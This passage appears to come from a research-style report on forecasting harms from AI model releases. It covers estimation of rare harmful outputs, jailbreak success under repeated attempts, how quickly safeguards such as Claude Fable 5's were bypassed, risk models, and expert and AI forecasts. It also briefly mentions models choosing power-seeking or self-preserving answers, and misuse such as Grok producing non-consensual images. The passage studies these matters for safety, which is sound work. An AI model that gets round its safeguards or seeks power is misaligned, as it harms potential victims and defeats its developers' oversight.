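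A bigger reservation is that most of the experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence of harmful instructions, or a key word within that sentence. Reading these probabilities directly from the model takes little compute, but a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers came closer to measuring the real danger by sampling 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counting those that contained the key word. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5, and 75% of them correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half.

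Jones and colleagues also forecast whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different standing instructions. In the cases important to a developer, where no test instruction made the bad answer the more likely one, the method's average error was 0.14, not much better than the baseline's 0.18.

All these tests assume that inputs after release come from the same source as the test inputs, and that only their number grows. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from a test of 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and they checked increases of about a thousandfold.

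### Cheaper and better estimates of small probabilities

Later researchers have mostly worked on the measurement problem. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, replaced the hand-picked sentence with a judge, a second model that decides whether any given answer is harmful. To avoid sampling millions of answers, they used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from this unsafe version, and then corrected for the change:

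estimated probability = average of [harmful (1 or 0) × probability under original model ÷ probability under unsafe version]

For example, suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original model. The original model's probability of giving a harmful answer is then 0.5 ÷ 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. On five small open models, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, so about 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000.

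Ordinary sampling also showed how misleading a single answer per prompt can be. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to the models, without any jailbreak:

| Model | Requests answered harmfully in a single try | Answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

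Small changes in wording made a large difference. One request about spreading xenophobia had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of getting a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B, but a paraphrase with the same meaning had a 28% chance. The lower figure was far too low for the researchers to check, since their comparison samples had only 10,000 answers each. The 28% figure is easy to check, though, and it suggests that judging a risk by one phrasing can mislead.

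Angell and colleagues then combined their estimates with extreme value theory, using 30% of 7,725 paraphrased requests to forecast the worst cases in the other 70%. The forecasts were reliable, but the test was easy. The larger group was little more than twice the size of the smaller one, and because the split was random, nearly every request in the larger group had a paraphrase in the smaller one.

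The method needs access to the model's weights, which developers have but most outside forecasters don't. The researchers also left out reasoning models and conversations of more than one turn. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) removes the need for an unsafe version of the model. It samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards half-written answers that seem likely to lead to the rare event. Identifying those answers still requires access to the model's internal signals.

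Researchers have also had to work out how to score estimates this small. Wu and Hilton tested early methods on tiny models, for single-word outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They had the true values from about 4 billion runs, while each method got about 65,000. If the true probability is *p* and the estimate is *q*, their penalty is

*p*/*q* − log(*p*/*q*) − 1

This is a proper scoring rule that depends only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, so a tenfold error counts equally at 1 in a thousand and 1 in a billion. An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety work. But the penalty is undefined for an estimate of zero, which is common when a search finds nothing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes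 a rule that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates. It also finds that one of the early methods tends to overestimate rare events, because it treats parts of the model's internal activity as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the model instead of the forecasting method. It trains AI agents so that the worst risk scores in a small set of tasks better predict the worst scores in a larger set. This could help a developer plan, but an agent that fails predictably may still fail too often to release.

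### Success against the number of attempts

An attacker who gets a refusal can simply try again. Suppose an attacker has a list of harmful requests and makes *N* attempts at each. Some requests are easy to get answered and others very hard, so success rises quickly at first and then slows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of difficulty with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For large numbers of attempts, this leads to a simple rule:

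share still unbroken after *N* attempts = share unbroken after *n* attempts × (*n*/*N*)^α

Here α comes from the results of the first *n* attempts. If 40% of requests are still unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, about 16% will be unbroken after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues tested the rule on 159 harmful requests with three automated attacks, two target models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A naive method had an error of 12.04 points, mainly because it assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. The largest error in their forecasts was about six points, and the forecasts were too low in nine of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge.

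This is a good result for a tenfold extrapolation, but the targets were weak. Every attack succeeded on at least 72% of requests by the thousandth attempt, so the experiments don't test how well the rule works when a safeguard holds nearly every time. They also show that ranking attacks by their success on one attempt can be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another at first but more successful by the fifteenth attempt.

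The rule can also fail when a forecaster extends it to too many attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that the apparent power law in a set of prompts eventually ends, because only the hardest prompt is left. After that, the chance that every attempt at that prompt has failed falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. The power law lasts longer in larger sets of prompts. A developer worried about one specific request, rather than the average over a benchmark, should therefore not rely on the power law at all. If attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* attempts at the request fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the formula from drug trials.

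The number of successes an attacker needs matters just as much. One answer may be enough to learn a single fact, but someone using a model throughout a cyberattack needs it to keep cooperating. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore measures the chance that every attempt succeeds. If a jailbreak works half the time, ten independent attempts have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one success, but only a 0.1% chance of all succeeding.

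### How long recent safeguards have lasted

These formulas treat attempts as independent and equally likely to succeed, but real attackers adapt, so their chance of success per attempt can rise. For attackers who adapt, forecasters have to rely on results from people who have tried to break real safeguards.

By December 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Getting answers about biological misuse from the first took 10 minutes of expert effort and used a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

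That fortyfold improvement is not a reliable forecast for the next model, because it comes from two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. UK AISI found the safeguards on other recent systems, and against other kinds of request, much easier to break. A model's general ability is also a poor guide. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, ability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

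Public competitions and bounties for reported jailbreaks bring in a wider range of attackers than a developer can hire. But as with incident counts, a forecaster also needs to know the exposure, which here is how many people took part and how long they spent.

Costs in dollars are easier to compare. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI attacked four leading models in the same way, with 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by experts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the results and counts a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

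| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert choice | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of a jailbreak at no less than about $14,000 for the two models that its tests failed to jailbreak. That minimum is a statistical estimate based on finding no successful attacks. By the 3/*n* rule, if 1,000 random combinations of techniques all fail, up to 0.3% of all combinations could still work. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so if the sample was representative, as many as 300,000 working jailbreaks could remain. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the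 model's responses, which a determined attacker would be likely to use.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, according to *Grounded*, with safeguards meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that people bypassed these safeguards within days. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and the company disabled the model for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026).

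Anthropic disputed how serious the failure was. It said the government's evidence was verbal and concerned a narrow jailbreak, not a universal one. It also found no sign that anyone had bypassed its strongest safeguards to produce truly dangerous content, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak, which fits Anthropic's account but supports it only weakly, because Anthropic had added a new filter before the July test.

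The filter blocks the technique behind the government's order "in over 99% of cases", as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The remaining risk depends on whether repeated attempts are independent. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the filter always blocks the same prompts, repeating them would achieve nothing. The filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*, so Anthropic can't keep tightening it without rejecting more of them.

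### Forecasting the time to a break

These records measure different things. UK AISI counts hours of expert work, FAR.AI counts dollars, and the news reports on Fable 5 give days since release. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs the number of days, which depends on how many people attack the model, how hard they try, and how strong its safeguards are.

Feng and colleagues have scored forecasts of the number of attempts needed. Using 200 attempts per request, they predicted how many it would take to break 95% of the requests:

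| Case | Predicted attempts | Actual attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First attack, Llama-3.1-8B | 466 | 484 |
| Second attack, Llama-3.1-8B | 382 | 320 |
| Second attack, GPT-4.1-mini | 197 | 223 |

The three predictions are within 20%, but none required extrapolating very far, and the last was for fewer attempts than the researchers had already made. To convert attempts into days, a forecaster would also have to predict how many attempts attackers will make each day and whether they will find a better method.

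*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) simulates misuse in calendar time, but assumes the date on which the safeguards fail. In the simulation, would-be attackers start at random times and progress slowly until a chosen day, when someone publishes a universal jailbreak. From then on, they progress as fast as they would with an unprotected model. A developer could use this to compare the harm from a jailbreak published after 30 days with the harm from one published after 300, but would still have to estimate how likely each is.

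Forecasts of that date must account for models that have not yet been jailbroken. If a safeguard has held for 60 days, its lifetime is at least 60 days, and dropping it from the data would make safeguards look weaker than they are. Medical researchers have standard methods for the same problem, which arises when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. The count of days should restart after a major change to the safeguards, such as Anthropic's 1 July filter for Fable 5.

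The forecaster also has to define, before release, what counts as a break. For the June version of Fable 5, a question on whether anyone would bypass the cyber restriction within a month would probably have resolved yes in the first week. A question on whether anyone would find a universal jailbreak could have resolved differently, but the hospital attack in the earlier example might need only a narrow one.

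## How well can experts, AI forecasters and risk models predict serious harm?

A developer that knew exactly when someone would break its safeguards would still not know how many people would then use the model to attack hospitals, or how much harm they would do. It can't learn either from testing the model. Forecasters can build a risk model, in which they estimate each step towards the harm and combine the results, or directly ask experts, skilled generalists or AI systems for the probability of the harm.

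### How a risk model reaches its number

For deliberate misuse, the calculation usually has this form:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An analyst estimates the harm in a world without the new AI model and in a world with it. The difference is the harm that the model adds.

Suppose 200 criminal groups each try to extort five hospitals a year. Without the AI, 2% of attempts succeed, and with it 3% do. Each success costs the hospital $2 million. (All of these numbers are invented.)

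Without the AI: 200 × 5 × 0.02 × $2 million = $40 million  
With the AI: 200 × 5 × 0.03 × $2 million = $60 million  
Added harm: $20 million a year

The added harm depends on four estimates: the number of groups, the attempts per group, the one-percentage-point increase in the success rate, and the damage. Suppose each true value could be three times higher or lower than its estimate. The added harm would be about $250,000 if all four were at the low end and $1.6 billion, or 6,561 times as much, if all four were at the high end.

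Errors usually cancel to some extent. If the four errors are independent, their logarithms follow a bell curve, and a factor of three either way covers 90% of the possibilities for each, then the combined uncertainty is a factor of 3^√4, or nine, either way. That gives a range of $2.2 million to $180 million. But the errors are probably not fully independent, since an expert who overrates criminals' skill will probably overrate several of the terms, and this would make the range wider.

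The extra percentage point is especially sensitive to error because it is the difference between two similar numbers. If the groups already succeeded 2.9% of the time without the AI, the added harm would fall from $20 million to $2 million. The AI might also attract new groups. If it raised the number from 200 to 300, the added harm would be $50 million.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* does a similar calculation for people trying to make a dangerous pathogen. It lets the chance of success depend on *t*, the time an attacker puts in:

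added harm = attempts × damage × average over *t* of [chance of success with AI − chance without AI]

It assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, so it would miss any newcomers.

### Published models of cyber and biological risk

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, led the development of nine cyber risk models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes scenarios ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to states spying on other governments. The models split each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the chances multiply, and small improvements at each step can greatly increase the overall chance of success. In an attack with ten steps, raising the chance at each step from 90% to 95% would raise the overall chance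 from 35% to 60%.

The inputs came from several places:

| Input | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Risk without AI | Past data from agencies, police, security companies and the press; an expert reviewed each model |
| The AI's ability | The hardest task it can solve on one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench |
| The AI's effect on ransomware attacks against small companies | Nine cybersecurity experts |
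| The AI's effect in the other eight scenarios | Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five invented experts; a human expert looked for implausible answers |

The human experts used a version of the Delphi method, in which people give estimates, discuss their disagreements and estimate again. Each expert had to provide 50 estimates for a single scenario, with ranges and reasons, and only nine of the 43 invited agreed to take part. Because of this workload and low participation, the researchers tried simulated experts. To combine the answers, they repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every term from that expert's ranges, and multiplied the values. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the general procedure.

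In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the AI of October 2025 than without AI. The two exceptions, spying by states and ransomware against large companies, probably don't show that AI reduces harm. Murray and colleagues attribute them partly to the simulated experts' estimates, which often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data, and this lowered the average.

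The researchers also had the simulated experts assess the small-company ransomware scenario, to compare them with the humans. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times as large. The humans also disagreed with one another far more about quantities than about probabilities. In the invented example, too, a forecaster would probably know least about the number of groups and the damage.

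Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders don't improve their defences in response. A developer could correct for the first assumption by multiplying the figures by the chance that attackers get past its safeguards. Replacing the experts' judgement about what a benchmark score means for crime would be harder, because no data connect scores to crime.

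*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) divides biological attacks by individuals or small groups into research, procurement, building and deployment. The resulting score is meant to resemble the expected number of casualties per incident. An average like this is easy to compare between AI models, but it doesn't show how likely different numbers of casualties are. A 1% chance of 100,000 casualties and a certainty of 1,000 have the same expected value, but a developer might reasonably refuse to release a model over only one of them. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

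### Expert forecasts of biological risk

Forecasters can also estimate the final probability directly, without estimating each step. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this for epidemics in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025. The study surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, generalists who had done unusually well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

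The main question was how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The researchers then asked for conditional forecasts:

| Condition | Median expert forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
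| Same, with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | 0.4% |

By these medians, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk that the AI adds. However, an AI developer controls only the jailbreak protection, and the law would have to require companies that sell genetic material to check their customers and orders. The forecast is also an opinion about measures that nobody had tested against a real attacker.

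Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025, when the institute tested it with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. This also undermines the 0.3% forecast, which should be an average of the probabilities with and without AI matching the virologists, weighted by how likely a match is. A forecaster who says 1.5% with a match and 0.3% overall can have given a match at most a 20% chance. Since AI had already matched the virologists, the experts' own reasoning supported the 1.5% figure.

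### A forecast that researchers could check

The same institute later asked forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial, which would be known within months. The nonprofit Active Site was running the trial to see whether AI helped novices with laboratory work. It gave 153 people eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

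Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted:

| | Completed all three tasks, internet only | Completed all three tasks, internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
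| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no measurable difference. Five of 76 people succeeded in one group and four of 77 in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit, but its results are hard to reconcile with the forecast of 27%. Superforecasters' predictions were closest, though the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance.

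Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test and overestimated how much it would help people do laboratory work. Raising all their estimates to correct the first error would have made the second worse. For release decisions, it seems hardest to predict from a test score what people can actually do with AI.

The trial's result applies only to the AI of mid-2025. After learning the result, the median forecaster expected 7% of the AI group to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Nobody knows yet whether these forecasts are too low.

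### Forecasts for the world as a whole

The institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. Both groups most often expected it to result from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

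The experts' 62% works out to roughly 4% a year if the risk is constant, and their answer about 2035 implies about the same rate. Like a forecast of total incidents, that 4% covers every developer's systems without separating out one model's share. The total might not fall if one developer didn't release its model, since attackers might use another.

The panel also estimated the probability of a far larger catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, with AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the estimates were 1% and 10%. The institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is correct for 2100, but the 2030 estimate increases more than twelvefold.

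Cybercrime gives forecasters something more regular to predict. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert's forecasts, in billions of dollars, were:

| AI progress to 2030 | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25 | 35 | 46 |
| Rapid | 31 | 50 | 70 |

These forecasts look low compared with the recent trend. If losses kept growing as fast as they did from 2022 to 2025, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031, well above the median forecast even for rapid progress. The experts did allow for losses this high, giving a one in four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. The forecasts will also be slow to score, because the FBI will have a figure for 2026 long before anyone knows whether progress to 2030 was slow or rapid, and therefore which row to compare the figure with.

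Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial public release on safety grounds by 2030. The US order against Claude Fable 5, two days after the survey closed, did not count because the model had already been released. A developer forecasting harm after a public release would have to allow for the possibility that a government will change the terms of that release.

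Another large survey shows how much the definition of harm matters. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method. According to MIT Sloan, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. If the 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. The institute's experts put the chance of an event killing 50 people or costing $100 billion by 2031 at only about 16% (a quarter of 62%).

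The risks in MIT's survey overlap, so 85% is too high. MIT's definition of a catastrophe also includes harms that could kill more than a million people, and intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, which nobody can count. Even so, a developer could reach a very different decision depending on which survey's probability it used.

### The record on AI progress

Experts have a longer record of forecasting AI progress than of forecasting harm, and they have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026. It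 had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

Forecasters did better on some shorter and narrower questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that the median forecast was about right for FrontierMath in 2025 and fairly close on several other benchmarks. The exception was Cybench, where forecasters were 20 percentage points too low. This error matters for predicting cyberattacks because Cybench is one of the two hacking benchmarks in SaferAI's models.

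A developer deciding on a release is in a better position than these forecasters, because it can test its own model's abilities instead of predicting them. It still has to predict what rival models will be able to do, what tools people will build around its model, and how criminals, defenders and governments will respond. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people with good records of forecasting AI have mostly earned them on technical questions and done worse on politics and culture. Its main example is a single set of predictions for 2026, so the evidence is suggestive at best. However, most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now, so they don't always underestimate AI's effects on society.

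### AI systems as forecasters

A developer could ask AI forecasters hundreds of questions about a release and update the answers daily. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasters with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. The institute had earlier projected, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, that AI would catch up in November.

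One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on the questions AI systems get now. Good Judgment, a forecasting firm with an interest in the result, objects to this "frozen human baseline" in *Not So Fast*, but the institute itself also acknowledges that the estimate becomes less reliable over time.

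The other weakness is that entrants get the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of 527 forecasters had convincingly beaten that price by August. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A forecaster may therefore be able to match the superforecasters on these questions by doing little more than staying close to the market price, and there is usually no market on the harm from an unreleased model.

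The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the first problem by having people and AI systems compete on new questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points. Four of the professionals still did better than every individual AI system. On ordinary questions, the best AI forecasters are now about as good as very good human forecasters.

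Release decisions depend on conditional questions, and AI seems weaker at these. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to believed AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they had no recent measurements.

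Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a developer about cause and effect. Suppose a company releases only its safest models to the public and keeps its riskiest ones for trusted testers. A forecaster who knows this might correctly predict less harm after a public release than after a restricted one, even though making any given model public would cause more harm than restricting it. The company needs to know how much harm the same model would cause under each type of release. Researchers at the institute are using the strategy game Freeciv to study how well AI answers such questions, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows.

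### Whether skill on common events carries over

Catastrophes are hard to forecast mainly because they happen too rarely to give forecasters feedback. The experts' two figures for a deadly epidemic were 0.3% and 1.5% a year. Each year without an epidemic slightly favours the lower figure, but it would take about 250 such years for the evidence to favour it by 20 to 1. Prediction markets don't help with the worst case because nobody could collect on a bet that AI will kill everyone, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*.

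In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, a proposal for regulators, Abaluck (2026) suggests that forecasters can use the same question format for a catastrophe and for lesser events that happen often enough to test the forecasts. The example of a catastrophe question is whether, if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 without enhanced safeguards, access to the model will be a substantial cause of an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029. The lesser events include security incidents short of disaster, results on biology benchmarks, and success at persuading people to do things that require some sacrifice.

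Forecasters can show skill with small probabilities. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events should see about three of them happen. If the true chance is 3%, about nine should happen, and there is only a 2% chance of seeing three or fewer. A few hundred questions can thus reveal a threefold error. Collecting that many would take centuries if forecasters had one question about a catastrophe each year, but perhaps only months if they forecast minor security incidents.

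It is much less clear that skill at predicting trial results carries over to predicting serious harm. Parry and colleagues could test this in a small way because their forecasters had predicted both the laboratory trial and the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion. The median forecast for the outbreak was 0.3% overall and 0.18% among the 15 people who had been most accurate about the trial. The middle half of all forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The most accurate group still disagreed widely, with the middle half of its forecasts running from 0.01% to 0.725%.

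Good average calibration can also hide errors on the questions that matter most. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), a study of about a million resolved forecasts found that they generally matched outcomes across 12 subject areas but were systematically biased in some highly consequential ones. Forecasters can only be tested on harms that someone has thought to ask about. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community* warns that if defenders concentrate on one threat, an attacker may choose another.

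Smaller events are most useful for testing forecasters when they have the same causes as the serious harm. If forecasters give a 20% chance of a confirmed AI-assisted attack that interrupts hospital care for a day, a developer could test them before relying on that number. It could ask them how many hospitals will report ransomware next quarter, how many will lose access to records for an hour, and how often investigators will find that the attackers used AI. It would be able to score their answers within a year. An engineered epidemic has few comparable smaller events, so choosing between forecasts of 0.3% and 1.5% still depends mainly on whose argument is more convincing.

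## Did predictions made before earlier releases come true?

Nobody can yet score expert forecasts of an engineered epidemic, but people have been issuing warnings about particular AI models since 2019, and some are old enough to check. Four questions apply to each warning:

- What did the developer, or anyone else, say might happen?
- Did they give a probability and a deadline?
- What happened?
- Did anyone take precautions because of the warning, and did these change the outcome?

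The last question is usually the hardest to answer, because the predicted harm is absent both when a warning led people to prevent it and when it was never going to happen.

### Harms that did not come

In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version. It warned that people could use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and phishing messages. OpenAI gave no probability or timeframe for these misuses, though it promised to discuss its release policy again in six months. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

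The delay probably doesn't explain why so little happened. Two researchers from Brown University had already published their own copy of the full-sized model in August, and anyone could use OpenAI's version after November. Neither seems to have led to a wave of automated disinformation. The warning looks wrong about GPT-2 but seems to describe later models much better, since people now often use AI for scams and impersonation. Because the warning had no deadline, readers can disagree about whether it was a false alarm or just early.

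Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, is harder to judge. The company couldn't rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, though it hadn't established this. In one of its trials, people using the model scored about two and a half times as high on a plan for acquiring a biological weapon as people with only the internet. As a precaution, Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models had. It gave no probability of an attack, and nobody has publicly linked the model to one.

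A quiet period after a precaution is very weak evidence about the original warning. Suppose there is an even chance that a warning is right. If it is right, the risk of an attack each year is 20% without safeguards and 2% with them, and if it is wrong the risk is zero. (These numbers are invented, and far too high for biological attacks.) After a year without an attack, the probability that the warning was right changes as follows:

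With safeguards: (0.5 × 0.98) ÷ (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 1) = 49.5%  
Without safeguards: (0.5 × 0.80) ÷ (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 1) = 44.4%

Active Site's laboratory trial is a better check on Anthropic's concern than the absence of attacks. In the trial, AI models from about the same period gave novices no measurable help. But it tested only a few tasks, and people with more training might have benefited.

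Most of the misuse that Anthropic reported later in 2025 did not involve biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which its stricter safeguards for Opus 4 were mainly meant to address. In August it described a criminal who had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to extort at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers. In November it described a spying campaign that had used Claude Code against about 30 targets, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. A forecast restricted to biological, chemical and nuclear threats would have missed both cases. Claude Code can run on several models, though, so these cases are weak evidence about Opus 4 in particular.

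### Warnings that developers did not follow

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI asked forecasters how the timing and publicity of the release would affect "acceleration risk", the danger that companies would race each other and lower their safety standards. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, and so would a quieter announcement than GPT-3's. OpenAI had already spent about six months on safety work and did not wait another six months. It summarised the forecasters' advice in GPT-4's system card but published no probabilities.

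Anthropic released its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4, and Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public a week later. These launches don't confirm the forecast, because both companies had started work well before GPT-4 came out. Scoring the forecast would require knowing how both companies would have behaved if OpenAI had waited until September. OpenAI could at least have published the forecasters' prediction for the release date it actually chose, such as how many comparable models rivals would launch within six months.

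The warning about xAI's chatbot Grok was much more specific. In August 2025, xAI introduced a "spicy" setting for generating images and video. Consumer and technology groups then warned that people would use it to make sexual images of others without their consent, but gave no probability or date. In late December, xAI made it easy to edit photographs that other people had posted on X, and users began asking Grok to undress the people in them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days.

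xAI limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026, and several days later announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then, regulators in several countries had stepped in.

A forecaster could have predicted this with very little information. Testers could have uploaded photographs and counted how often Grok agreed to undress the person. There was also good evidence of demand. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used a commercial app to make nude images of their classmates in 2023. Grok gave all of X's users a similar tool. A more accurate forecast would probably have made little difference to a company that had already received the warning and released the feature anyway.

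### A harm that nobody measured

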